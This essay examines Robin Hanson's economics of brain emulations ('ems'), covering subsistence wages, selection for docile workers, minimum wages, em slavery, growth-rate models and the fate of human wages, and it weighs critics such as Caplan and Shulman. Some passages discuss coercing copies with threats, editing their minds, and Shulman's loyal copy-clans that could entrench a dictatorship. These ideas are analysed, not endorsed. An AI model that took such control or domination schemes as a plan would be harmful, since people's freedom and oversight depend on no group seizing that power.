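Falling wages also change who the workers are. At $20 an hour, a fairly wide range of people might agree to be copied, but at $2, only those who don't mind working nearly all the time for very little would, and they would soon make up most of the population. Hanson described this in 1994 as Darwinian selection on values. This selection can work much faster than it does in humans, because copying is quick and passes on the original's attitudes exactly.

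Investors would speed up the selection of workers who accept low pay. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would lend most to capable people who will keep working when pay is low, and those people would be copied most. Ems who don't mind ending as spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then shut down, would also have an advantage because they would take work that others turn down.

In another footnote, Hanson specifies that the low wage is per unit of product, not per hour. An em who asks for 10% more an hour but gets 20% more done costs less per unit, so selection favours her. Hanson therefore expected ems to give up comforts that cost more than they add in output, but not to become as poor as possible. A clan that made copies just because it liked having them would grow quickly at first, then lose ground to clans that invested more carefully.

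The book's *Introduction* describes the resulting population as very able workaholics who love their jobs. Caplan thinks this undermines the rest of the book. He argues that if employers can choose from all of humanity, they will choose the most docile and robot-like people, and Hanson's comparisons with ordinary human behaviour will be wrong. This objection hardly matters for wages, because docile workers would also accept low pay, but it is a bigger problem for predictions about ems' friendships, politics or leisure.

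A weaker point in the argument is consent, because the original agrees to the copying but the copy has to live with the result. Someone who didn't care about her copies might agree to lives they would hate. Lenders have some reason to avoid such people, since a miserable copy may refuse to work and leave its loan unpaid, but this protects copies only as long as they are free to refuse.

### Low pay and hardship

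For a human, a subsistence wage usually means hunger, cold and illness. An em in a virtual home need not suffer any of these. Even the poorest em could have a splendid home, because it costs so little compared with running the em's brain. Hanson adds that poverty carries less shame when nearly everyone is poor. But an em on this wage lacks free time. The *Introduction* says that most ems can barely afford to exist while working hard for half or more of their waking hours.

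It is less clear whether such lives would be good. Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that creating people whose lives are worth living is good, even if the lives are modest. The wage argument shows only that some ems would choose to go on working at that pay, which is weak evidence that they are happy, and weaker still if employers can alter their workers' minds. Slate Star Codex warns of built-in stimulants that stop an em's attention from wandering, and of bosses who control an employee's sense of reward. An em altered in that way might be eager to work even if its life was going badly. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if drugs or even torture proved effective at changing ems' values, someone would probably use them, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

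Hanson's book argues that pain must be a poor motivator for skilled work, because employers today rarely hurt their workers. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked very hard under the threat of execution. Hanson also argues that slavery earns an owner little when wages are near subsistence, because there are almost no wages to take. But an owner might also use threats to get more work out of the same hardware, and where the best clan leads the second best by 3%, a 10% gain in output would be decisive. Low wages alone are a poor protection against cruelty. Selection for willing workers is a better one, since an owner has little to gain by threatening someone who already wants to work all day.

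The most common hardship would probably be losing a job. An em's virtual home may cost almost nothing, but someone still has to pay for the processors, power, cooling and space needed to run the em. If the em in our example saved the whole 5-cent competition premium throughout its career, it would have $1,000. That would pay for 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks as the em experiences them, which would pass in 50 minutes of clock time at its normal speed. Slowing to human speed would make the savings last six calendar weeks, but the em would experience no more time than before. It could also have itself saved to a file and wait for work, but it would run again only if someone wanted to hire it rather than a younger copy of the same person, which might be available for the same price.

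## Checking whether wages would stop above subsistence

The illustrative em earns $1.60 per hour worked, 7% more than the $1.50 needed to cover its hardware. In his review of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Peter McCluskey asks whether Hanson means wages 1% or 50% above subsistence, and worries that short summaries of the book will hide the difference. He reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. An unsigned reply under the review, written as if by Hanson, guesses that about 10% is typical.

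The difference is large for the em. Suppose it keeps the whole margin, and either works less or saves the money over a career of 20,000 working hours:

| Margin over subsistence | Hourly wage | Extra free time in every 24 hours | Or savings at the end of the career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.515 | 10 minutes | $300, enough to run for 12 days |
| 10% | $1.65 | 1 hour 27 minutes | $3,000, enough for 4 months |
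| 50% | $2.25 | 5 hours 20 minutes | $15,000, enough for 20 months |

With a 1% margin the em gains a coffee break, and with 50% it gains an evening.

Even these figures apply only to ems with steady work. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that an em paid only subsistence while employed would starve as soon as it lost its job, even briefly. An unsigned reply compared this to saying that humans earn less than subsistence as CEOs because most people can't get hired as one. The comparison fails because the commenter was talking about one em's income over its lifetime, not an average over everyone who might want the job.

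The illustrative em's 5-cent competition premium would cover unemployment for about 3% of the time it runs. To survive being unemployed a tenth of the time, it would need $1.67 an hour before training costs. It could not insist on that wage, because employers could hire a rival willing to stop running between jobs. Unemployment would therefore shorten ems' lives without raising their pay, unless clans insured their members or the law gave stored ems the right to run again.

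### Minimum wages and limits on copying

A minimum wage for ems has to be set per subjective hour. A floor of $15 per clock hour would not raise the pay of the illustrative em, which works 800 subjective hours in each clock hour and already earns $1,280 for them.

A floor of $15 per subjective hour would have a large effect, mainly by ruling out every job worth less than that. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson said that the law could raise pay far above the cost of an em only by preventing most ems from existing. Hughes agreed and was content with that. He compared it to the laws that sent children to school instead of to the fields, which weakened the economic reason for having children, and he argued that people who don't yet exist have no rights.

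A limit on copying would also raise pay by making workers scarce, but the extra pay might not go to the ems. If the law requires a permit for each copy, whoever holds the permit can charge for it, so an em would gain only if it held its own permit.

Both policies would give employers a reason to cheat. In Hanson's example, an em's hardware costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. A firm with 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year in legal wages. Its owner could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. In the illustrative economy with a $15 minimum, each dollar of hidden hardware would replace $10 of legal wages. To stop this, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an em efficiently, or work out how many workers were needed to make each product.

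For this reason, Hanson finds it hard to imagine regulation raising pay more than tenfold. He meant this limit to be discouraging, because he assumed an unregulated wage of $1 a year. But ten times the illustrative wage is $16 an hour, far better than anything in the table.

Hughes thought that technology would make enforcement cheaper. He said he sped every day but had got only two tickets in ten years, because no state can afford enough traffic police. A tracker in every car, however, could issue fines automatically. Electricity use could also expose hidden ems. If electricity makes up the same share of their costs as it does for the El Capitan supercomputer, a hundred ems running at 1,200 times human speed would draw about 200 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. At human speed, they would draw only about 180 kilowatts but take 1,200 times as long to do the same work.

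Hughes also suggested limiting ems to a 50-hour week. This would raise the hardware cost of an hour's work from $1.50 to $3.36, because the em would be idle for 118 of the week's 168 hours. But a spur made for a two-hour job never reaches a weekly limit, so employers would switch to spurs unless the law counted hours across the whole clan. His other proposal, that ems keep at least 30% of their processing for themselves, would change little for an em that already has a third of its time off, unless sleep didn't count toward the 30%.

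The biggest threat to all these laws is a jurisdiction without them. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages would put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage, and that the few places quick to adopt em-friendly practices would soon dominate the world. If a free zone started with 1% of the regulated countries' output and doubled its output every month, while they doubled theirs every two months, it would catch up in about 13 months. But a wage floor might not slow growth that much, and regulated countries that made most of the world's chips could refuse to sell them to the zone. Still, Hanson and Hughes agreed that wage laws for ems would need global governance. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that a ban in one country would only delay ems, and that the transition would then be more sudden because hardware would be cheaper.

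Ems themselves might make good inspectors. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes officials who are all copies of one trusted em. A fresh copy from the same saved file replaces each official after a short shift, so their loyalties have no time to drift and they carry no secrets away. Rival governments could send joint teams and watch each other's ems. Shulman warns that such a force could as easily uphold a permanent dictatorship as a liberal constitution.

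A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a national minimum wage, but a lot of weight to a treaty that includes hardware inspections and takes effect before ems become cheap.

### Taxing copies and paying them

Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them. If a government charges 50 cents for every subjective hour that an em runs, running the em costs $1.50 an hour instead of $1, and the wage that covers its costs rises from $1.50 to $2.25. Official statistics would show a 50% pay rise, but the em would have no more free time. While hardware is scarce, wages might not rise, because hardware owners would have to cut their rents to keep their customers. A forecaster has to subtract the tax before comparing a taxed wage with subsistence.

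A basic income for ems could lower their wages. Hughes supports one, but if every copy received 50 cents for each hour it ran, a new copy could get by on a wage of 75 cents instead of $1.50. Employers would soon pay that little, and the number of copies claiming the money would grow until the fund ran short. Paying each clan instead would not reward extra copying, but it would require deciding who is poor, a question Hanson put to Hughes several times. A clan with a million members is rich as a whole even though each member is poor. Hughes said he didn't know the answer, but suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

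### Clans that hold out for more

A clan could also raise its pay by limiting its own numbers. Hanson expected some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make, so they could charge more than their running costs and recover the cost of training. But as his critics noted, a copy facing deletion may break its contract and work for less.

Human workers sometimes keep wages up without any contract. For *Scabs*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) worked with employers who offered jobs in informal day-labour markets. Most unemployed people in these markets would privately prefer working below the going wage to not working. *A Supply Side Rationale for Wage Floors* reports that 18% of workers accepted a wage cut when the offer was private, and that acceptance fell by 74% when other workers could see. Nine in ten said that others would be angry with anyone who accepted.

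Copies who share a reputation might put at least as much pressure on each other. But a norm like this would be fragile between clans, because a single em who ignored it could be copied enough times to fill the whole trade.

Shulman has a stronger answer to undercutting. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are each ready to die for their shared aims. Such a group could avoid making too many copies without a court to enforce the agreement. Its founders would build it by testing copies exhaustively, keeping the most loyal, and ending each copy before its values changed. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care equally about one another.

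The same loyalty would make the group more productive, because members would let the group restart them from a rested copy for every short task, as the hospital did with its surgeon. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best.

Suppose a superorganism gets twice as much work as an independent em out of each hour of hardware. It can then pay up to $2 an hour for hardware that the independent em can only just afford at $1. As the superorganism grows, it raises hardware rents or lowers the price of the work, until the independent em can no longer pay its rent. The superorganism may earn well above its costs, but it would probably spend the surplus on more experiments rather than on leisure for its members.

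In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that ordinary property rights and contracts would deliver most of these gains. Before it is copied, an em can agree that the copy's life will end when its money runs out. He also noted that shared values hold teams together much better than they hold nations together. A group that allowed only brief copies of one central em would learn slowly, because no one can merge what different copies have learned.

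These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world, but a group only has to control one trade to affect wages. Hanson accepts that ems trained for the same work could coordinate a little more easily. Shulman's argument is strongest for rare skills, where undercutting does the most damage. Even there, a group that charged much more than the cost of training would attract rival clans. Hanson also expects em societies to be wary of clans that cooperate too closely. On Overcoming Bias, he compares such clans to the strong family clans that industrial societies gave up to gain flexibility.

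The key number is how many independent clans can do each job. If three companies owned every usable scan, they could easily organise a cartel.

### Scarce skills and reluctance to be copied

A skill stays scarce only as long as nobody can make unauthorized copies of the people who have it. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy could turn it into millions of enslaved workers. High pay for rare skills therefore depends on good computer security.

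Constant improvement is a more reliable source of higher pay. A commenter on Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined an em that does the same work with 10% less processing power. Its hardware would cost $1.35 per hour worked, so it could charge slightly less than its rivals, take over an industry, and earn almost 15 cents an hour above its costs until someone matched the improvement. It would pay 5% of its wages to the researchers who made the change. If such discoveries kept coming, some ems would always earn more than subsistence, but which ones did would keep changing.

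Reluctance to be copied would do less to keep wages above subsistence. Hanson distinguished two points at which an em population might stop growing. It reaches a "values limit" when almost no capable em thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. It reaches a "subsistence limit" when any further cut in living standards would make ems so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. People with today's values would stop at the first limit. But if clans willing to be copied began as 1% of the population and doubled every month, while everyone else refused, the willing clans would be a majority within seven months.

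It also seems that willing people would not be hard to find. Shulman cites a survey asking philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey did not ask whether it is acceptable to die while a copy lives on, which is closer to a spur's situation.

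Reluctance could matter more at first. If only ten people have been scanned, at $100 billion each, perhaps none of them would work for $1.50 an hour. Wages might then stay high until scans became cheaper.

### Whether the workers would have time for anything but work

Caplan predicts that employers would copy the most docile people, and he points out on Econlib (2016) that owners don't have to spend money frightening workers who already obey. Working from that prediction, he checked quotations from five randomly chosen pages of Hanson's *The Age of Em* and judged the book 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63% wrong from the same verdicts, and said the figure would be 31% without Caplan's assumption that ems are literally robot-like.

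Hanson answered in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter so much only if ems often rebelled and did great damage. In that case employers would do better to hire free workers, who have less to rebel against. He also argued that the most productive people today are nothing like robots, and challenged Caplan to name any who are. This is fair evidence about surgeons and executives, but weaker about a million em copies processing insurance claims.

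Historical working hours give Hanson some support. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and still had recognisably human lives. An em working twelve hours every day would work 84 hours a week, only slightly above that range.

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, worries more about what employers would do to the copies than about whom they would copy. Researchers could try a change on thousands of ems and restore any that it damaged. He expects them to remove sexual desire almost at once, then daydreaming, and eventually every thought unrelated to the task at hand, so the economy might keep growing with nobody in it who enjoyed anything.

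Hanson replies that human habits are more useful than Alexander thinks. Breaks improve work even when workers are already motivated. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities that nobody asked them to look for. People who build relationships and handle office politics often do better than those who just complete their tasks, and love and sex help maintain relationships.

All of this applies to an em that keeps a job for years, but much less to a spur. A spur needs no breaks, has little use for office friendships, and loses any stray idea it doesn't write down. Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies like this, so his reply covers only a minority of the workforce.

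On the other hand, spurs give employers less reason to alter anyone, because using spurs already saves nearly all the hardware time that other workers spend resting. Alexander's scenario therefore depends on changes that increase output per hour. If someone found a safe one, competition would spread it quickly, because even a 3% advantage is enough to win a trade. Experiments on emulated animals would be the first place to look for such changes.

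### Who keeps the difference between an em's pay and its costs

The analysis so far assumes that an em keeps whatever it earns above its costs, but someone else might own it. Caplan (2016), in a post on Econlib, argues that most ems would effectively be slaves, because most people, and therefore the law, wouldn't see them as human, and because humans would at first control which brains were copied and what happened to the copies. He thinks that, apart from morality and law, masters' only selfish reason to hold back is that they don't know how much a worker can do. With ems, they could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then punish every other copy that fell short. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a good outcome.

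Hanson objects in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first ems must be either murder victims or volunteers who expect decent treatment. The need for volunteers gives the originals some bargaining power, but this protects later copies only if the terms they negotiate bind whoever owns the scan.

In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey argued that a human owner who checked on fast ems once a day would be leaving them alone for three or four subjective years at a time, like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners would have to rely on em managers, who would have most of the real control. Test results would also be a poor guide unless the work stayed much the same for years.

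If owned and free ems work equally well, an employer will pay the same $1.60 for either. Ownership determines who gets what is left after costs. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* describes a slave owner's income as the slave's output minus the cost of subsistence, upkeep and management. Buyers bid the price of a slave up to the expected value of that income. A skilled blacksmith sold for 55% more than a prime field hand, so the return on his skill went to his owner.

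An owner could take very little from an ordinary em. Of the 10 cents it earns above subsistence, 5 repay the cost of training. Paying a supervisor the same wage to watch 32 ems would use up the other 5. A commenter on Hanson's post *The Future of Slavery* observed that a thin enough margin can't cover the cost of guards. Owners could still profit if threats raised output, or if their ems had rare skills.

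Caplan says that a worker's credible threat to quit has "massive distributional effects". If an em earned $1.60 an hour, the threat would mainly protect its rest and safety. At $2.25, it would also protect the 75 cents an hour left after the em's running cost of $1.50. A law or cartel that raised wages would therefore make ems more profitable to own, and higher pay would help them only if they also had the right to keep it.

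Hanson thinks outright ownership would be rare because complex work suffers when the worker has no stake in it. He describes several arrangements for controlling a worker. Under full control, an owner dictates every action and uses pain to enforce it. Under mixed control, workers manage the details and keep some income. Under debt, workers owe a fixed sum or a share of their earnings but otherwise choose their own jobs and homes. He expects debt to be good enough for most jobs that emulations do.

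His historical case is weaker. He says slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some of the review's statements are wrong. In the 1860 census, enslaved people were about a third of the population of the slave states.

Hanson's debt package already covers ems that begin life owing money for their hardware and training. How free such an em is depends on whether it can change employers, refuse to be copied, and go bankrupt without losing control of its own file.

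## Estimating economic growth and what humans would earn

The illustrative em spends $1.50 of every $1.60 it earns on hardware, energy and upkeep. That money goes to the owners of the computers, the power stations and the land under them. If the owners spend it on more computers, the economy gains workers as well as machines, which is the main reason to expect faster growth than today's. Hanson's 1998 paper gives the simplest account of how much faster the economy would grow and what would happen to human pay.

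### Hanson's growth model

Hanson starts from an equation that economists use for ordinary economies and gives computers a term of their own:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, and L is labour. M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them. K is all other capital, including factories, roads and training. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. For example, if α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. If workers earn what one more worker would add to output, α is also the share of output that goes to labour.

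Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. These sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as might happen if land or some other necessity were in fixed supply. He chose cautious values so that nobody could attribute a dramatic result to the assumptions.

To let machines replace people, he splits labour into its human and machine parts, L = H + U. A unit of either kind of computer costs P. Output then pays for consumption, C, and for new capital, where a prime marks the rate at which a stock is growing:

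Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

To attract investors, a computer has to earn more than the interest rate, I, that other capital must earn, because its resale value falls as newer computers get cheaper. If computer prices fall at a yearly rate d, a computer with price P must earn (I + d) × P a year. With prices halving every two years, d is about 35%, so at 5% interest a $1,000 computer has to earn about $400 a year.

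At first computers are expensive, and a machine worker would earn less than an ordinary computer of the same price. Investors therefore buy none, all labour is human, and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person. Meanwhile P keeps falling. Eventually a machine worker would earn as much as the ordinary computer, and investors start buying machine workers until the extra labour has pushed the wage down to (I + d) × P. Every later fall in P makes a few more machine workers worth buying, so if interest rates are steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Humans get the same wage as the machines because they do the same work.

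For an economy growing at a steady rate g, the model gives:

g = (a + α̃n + γ̃d) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here a is the growth of general technology, which Hanson puts at 1% a year, and n is human population growth, 1.5%. The shares with a tilde depend on whether humans or machines do the work. α̃ is the share of output that goes to labour only humans can supply, and γ̃ is the share that goes to computers of either kind. When machines become able to do every job, labour's entire 0.25 share moves from α̃ to γ̃.

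| Who does the work | α̃ | γ̃ | Top of fraction | Bottom of fraction | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only assist humans | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 0.104 | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months |
| Humans keep jobs worth 5% of output | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.28 | 31% | 27 months |

The numerator grows fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator falls by half because labour no longer lags behind the rest of the economy.

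Nearly all of this acceleration depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling (d = 0), an economy of machine workers would grow at 4.3% a year, the same rate as in the first row. If they fell only as fast as the links between chips have been improving (1.4-fold every two years), the economy would take nearly three years to double. With these cautious exponents, the ability to copy workers adds little to growth by itself.

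The exponents matter even more. Hanson also tries raising all three by 20%, while lowering a so that growth before machine labour stays the same. Doubling every input then raises output by 90% instead of 71%, and the doubling time drops below six months. Raising the exponents by 28% cuts the doubling time to one month. Doubling every input then raises output by 98%, and I doubt anyone can measure a whole economy well enough to tell 98% from 90%.

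In another variation of the model, technology improves with experience, so faster growth brings faster progress. Moving jobs worth 0.9% of output from humans to computers then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 1% makes growth accelerate without limit. Computers have probably taken over more than 1% of paid work since 1998 with no such effect, so Hanson was right to keep this version out of his main estimate.

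### Other routes to a doubling every month

Hanson's figure of a month comes from two arguments. The historical one appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming populations. If the next jump is of similar size, Hanson writes, the economy will take between a week and a month to double.

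His own numbers imply slower growth than a doubling every week. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. A doubling every month, a 180-fold jump, falls within that range.

Two jumps are also very few to extrapolate from. The 1998 paper cites an earlier projection by Hanson, based on the same kind of historical data, with a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without such a change. Hanson's method has produced doubling times of both one to two years and about a week, depending on how he fitted the historical data.

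The second argument is based on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson notes that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. But a printer also needs plastic, metal, electricity and a building, and these estimates leave out the industries that supply them.

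*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes those suppliers. It takes official tables showing what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, adds the equipment each one uses and how quickly it wears out, and replaces every worker with robots and computers. It then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With today's methods and factories running around the clock, output doubles in about 11 months. Allowing for construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels lengthens that to 14 months. If people also consume part of the output, at the rate that is optimal in a standard economic model, doubling takes a little over two years.

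These estimates are for an economy already devoted to growth, where machinery makers' share of output is 16 times what it is today and metal producers' share is 11 times. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services to grow that fast, and Binder expects the change to take several years. Its speed depends partly on how much the old economy invests, but the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that this investment doesn't affect the final growth rate.

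In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, firms can redesign production for a world without human workers. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back older methods that use more labour and less equipment. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder thinks existing methods can't go much faster, mainly because of delay.

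Suppose new equipment takes τ years to start working and then produces its own value r times a year. The economy's annual growth rate g then satisfies g = r × e^(−gτ). If the economy doubles monthly, each extra month of delay doubles the r needed to sustain that growth, because the economy doubles during that month. With a three-month delay, about what Binder considers achievable for factories, working equipment would have to produce its own value every five or six days.

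Smaller machines might allow faster growth. A commenter on the third part reasons that most industrial processes run five times faster in equipment one-fifth the size, and calculates that the economy would double in five weeks. Miniature equipment would suit Hanson's ems, some of whom have bodies a few millimetres tall, but nobody has built an economy that runs on it.

Binder also assumes, as Hanson did in 1994, that a human-level mind needs only 10^15 operations per second. If it needs 10^19, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, one em would need more than 300 of Binder's servers, costing about $140 million. Binder values a robot's round-the-clock labour at $260,000 a year, so the em would take more than 500 years to pay for itself, and no em economy would develop.

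### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that an economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that something as simple as zoning could hold it back. Natural resources and good locations are limited, things go wrong, and if ems are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate, which would make the economy double every seven or eight years. In a later post on Econlib, he says the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

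Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry, both of which were delayed by obstacles that people eventually overcame. He adds that, as with minimum wages, the first places to overcome the obstacles might soon dominate the world. In another Overcoming Bias post, he says that Caplan seems to accept the standard growth models, so their real disagreement is about bottlenecks.

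Caplan has a stronger case against monthly doubling than against annual doubling. To rule out annual doubling, he needs a bottleneck that machines can't widen in a year, and the physical ones Binder examined aren't tight enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting under Caplan's post, could read it only as a claim that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. Political limits are harder to dismiss, because Binder's tables show what it costs to run factories that governments have already approved. They give little evidence of whether governments would approve doubling everything within a year or two. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be confident of it, with regulation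 and physical bottlenecks among the main open questions.

In Hanson's model, which includes a mild version of Caplan's point about crucial tasks, jobs that only humans can do lengthen the economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27. The effect is small because firms in the model can always make up for scarce human labour by using more of other inputs. If only humans could do some indispensable task, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which they could increase their output of it.

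| Estimate | Doubling time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | At least 7 years | Bottlenecks that nobody removes |
| Hanson's 1998 model, with some human-only jobs | 27 months | Those jobs keeping 5% of output |
| Binder, with human consumption | About 26 months | Today's production methods |
| Hanson's 1998 model | 18 months | Computer prices halving every two years |
| Binder, reinvesting everything | 14 months | Today's production methods |
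| Binder, redesigned production | 4 to 8 months | Known methods, chosen for growth |
| Hanson's model with higher exponents | Under 6 months | Doubling inputs raising output by 90% |
| Past growth jumps | 3 weeks to 3 months | A pattern seen twice |
| Self-copying printers | 1 to 5 weeks | Suppliers keeping pace |

A forecaster who shortens the economy's doubling time from 18 months to one month has to assume that almost nothing important is in fixed supply and that new equipment starts working within weeks of being ordered. The 1998 model accounts for fixed supply but not for delays, because it treats all capital as available as soon as someone pays for it. Meeting both conditions would probably require a new manufacturing technology. For an economy with cheap ems and today's factories, a doubling time of one to two years is a better central estimate, and the illustrative economy's monthly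 doubling is an optimistic case.

Even with such a technology, monthly doubling couldn't last long on Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight delivers roughly 9,000 times as much to the whole planet. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match all of that sunlight in about 13 months. By then, the economy would have to move into space or find ways to grow without using more energy.

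Fast growth also makes hardware more expensive to rent. When the economy doubles every month, investors can double their money every month elsewhere, so a computer has to bring in about 69% of its price in rent each month. For an em to cost $1 an hour, its hardware can therefore cost no more than about $1,050 to buy. If buyers could spread that cost over five years without interest, as in the earlier estimate for El Capitan, the same hardware would cost 2.4 cents an hour. A forecaster who combines monthly doubling with a running cost calculated at today's interest rates will therefore underestimate the cost of ems by a factor of about forty.

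### What would happen to human wages

An employer who can hire an em for $1.60 an hour won't pay a human more for the same work. At that wage, a person working 2,000 hours a year earns $3,200, which is too little to live on in a rich country. If computer prices kept halving every two years, the hourly wage would fall to about 80 cents after two years and 10 cents after eight. An em could live on that because its costs would have fallen too, but a human would still need as much food.

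The fall could come quickly. In a version of the 1998 model where jobs differ in how well they suit machines, Hanson supposes that humans' advantage over computers is three times greater in a job at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

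IEEE Spectrum compares automation to a rising sea, with machines doing the jobs under water and humans doing those on dry land. While the water rises up a steep shore, it covers few jobs at a time, and cheap machine work raises the value of the remaining human work. Brain emulations would be more like a flood across a wide plateau, because a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a human at most mental tasks. Once it is cheap enough for one job, it is nearly cheap enough for all of them.

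Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a similar ceiling for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He writes a worker's wage as:

W = A × CEU

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of computing needed to replace a worker in her hardest-to-automate task. A now stands for the value of one unit of computing rather than the level of technology. Workers still earn something because each one frees computers for other uses, but their pay stops rising with output. As the stock of computers grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

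Under this formula, people earn the most by moving to the work that takes machines the most computing. With designed AI, some tasks might take thousands of times more computing than others. An em runs the same brain model whether it writes a contract or a poem, so a human would gain very little by moving from one desk job to another. Jobs that need a body, or a real human, would be better protected.

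Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages than Hanson. He proves that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be at least as high as before the machines arrived. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole can't earn less than that. He notes that the proof fails if workers need something else that is scarce, because people in the zone would have to outbid the machines for it. A farmer who rents land could lose it to a data centre, for example, while one who owns land could carry on as before. Restrepo argues that even then, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. That is reassuring for people who own some of those resources, but wages alone could still fall, as Hanson predicts.

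In 2025 Epoch AI published a gloomier analysis of AI that can replace humans in every task, including physical work. It estimated about a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within a century. In the short run, AI workers might multiply much faster than railways and factories, leaving each worker with less equipment. New technology could offset this for many years, but it can't improve for ever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy will push wages down to the cost of keeping a worker going, which will probably be lower for an AI than for a human.

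The probabilities are personal guesses, but the reasoning applies to ems in any job they can do. It is also a reply to a common argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle implies that humans could always find paid work, but their pay might be too low to buy enough food.

Some human jobs might survive because customers want a person. In Hanson's model, pay for these jobs again rises with output. If labour's share of output fell overnight from 25% to 5%, wages would drop by four-fifths, but with output doubling every 27 months they would recover in a little over five years. Many workers couldn't wait that long, and labour's share may fall below 5%. In his post *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Eli Dourado recalls that people once expected software travel agents to chat with customers like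 human ones, but customers preferred a website, which doesn't need small talk or politeness. Dourado uses the example to argue that employers will want fewer ems than Hanson thinks, but it is also a reason not to count on a large demand for human company.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If computers are scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate one task at a time, while workers move to other tasks and total wages rise. If the limit is knowledge, a breakthrough can cut some workers' pay at once. Either could be the last obstacle to ems. If the brain model is finished while hardware is still expensive, ems would replace surgeons and executives first, and everyone else over many years. If hardware is already cheap by then, ems could replace most office workers as fast as factories could build the computers.

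### Living on capital

People who own part of the em economy could stop working and still get richer. Hanson expects their wealth to grow about as fast as the economy, with interest rates to match. If the return on savings equals the growth rate, and the prices of food and housing don't change, a person who needs $20,000 a year would have to own:

| Doubling time | Yearly return | Savings needed |
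|---|---|---|
| Today's economy, for comparison | 5% | $400,000 |
| 27 months | 31% | $64,000 |
| 18 months | 45% | $44,000 |
| 1 month | 832% | $2,400 |

The assumption about prices could easily fail. Epoch AI warns that a large enough population of machines could bid up the price of land until food became expensive. Hanson expects very high rents wherever ems cluster, so retired humans would do better to live far from em cities, preferably in homes they own.

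Few people now hold their wealth in a suitable form, because most of it is their ability to earn wages. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to spread their assets across mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages, and save more if they couldn't do either. He noted that the same advice applies if designed AI comes first.

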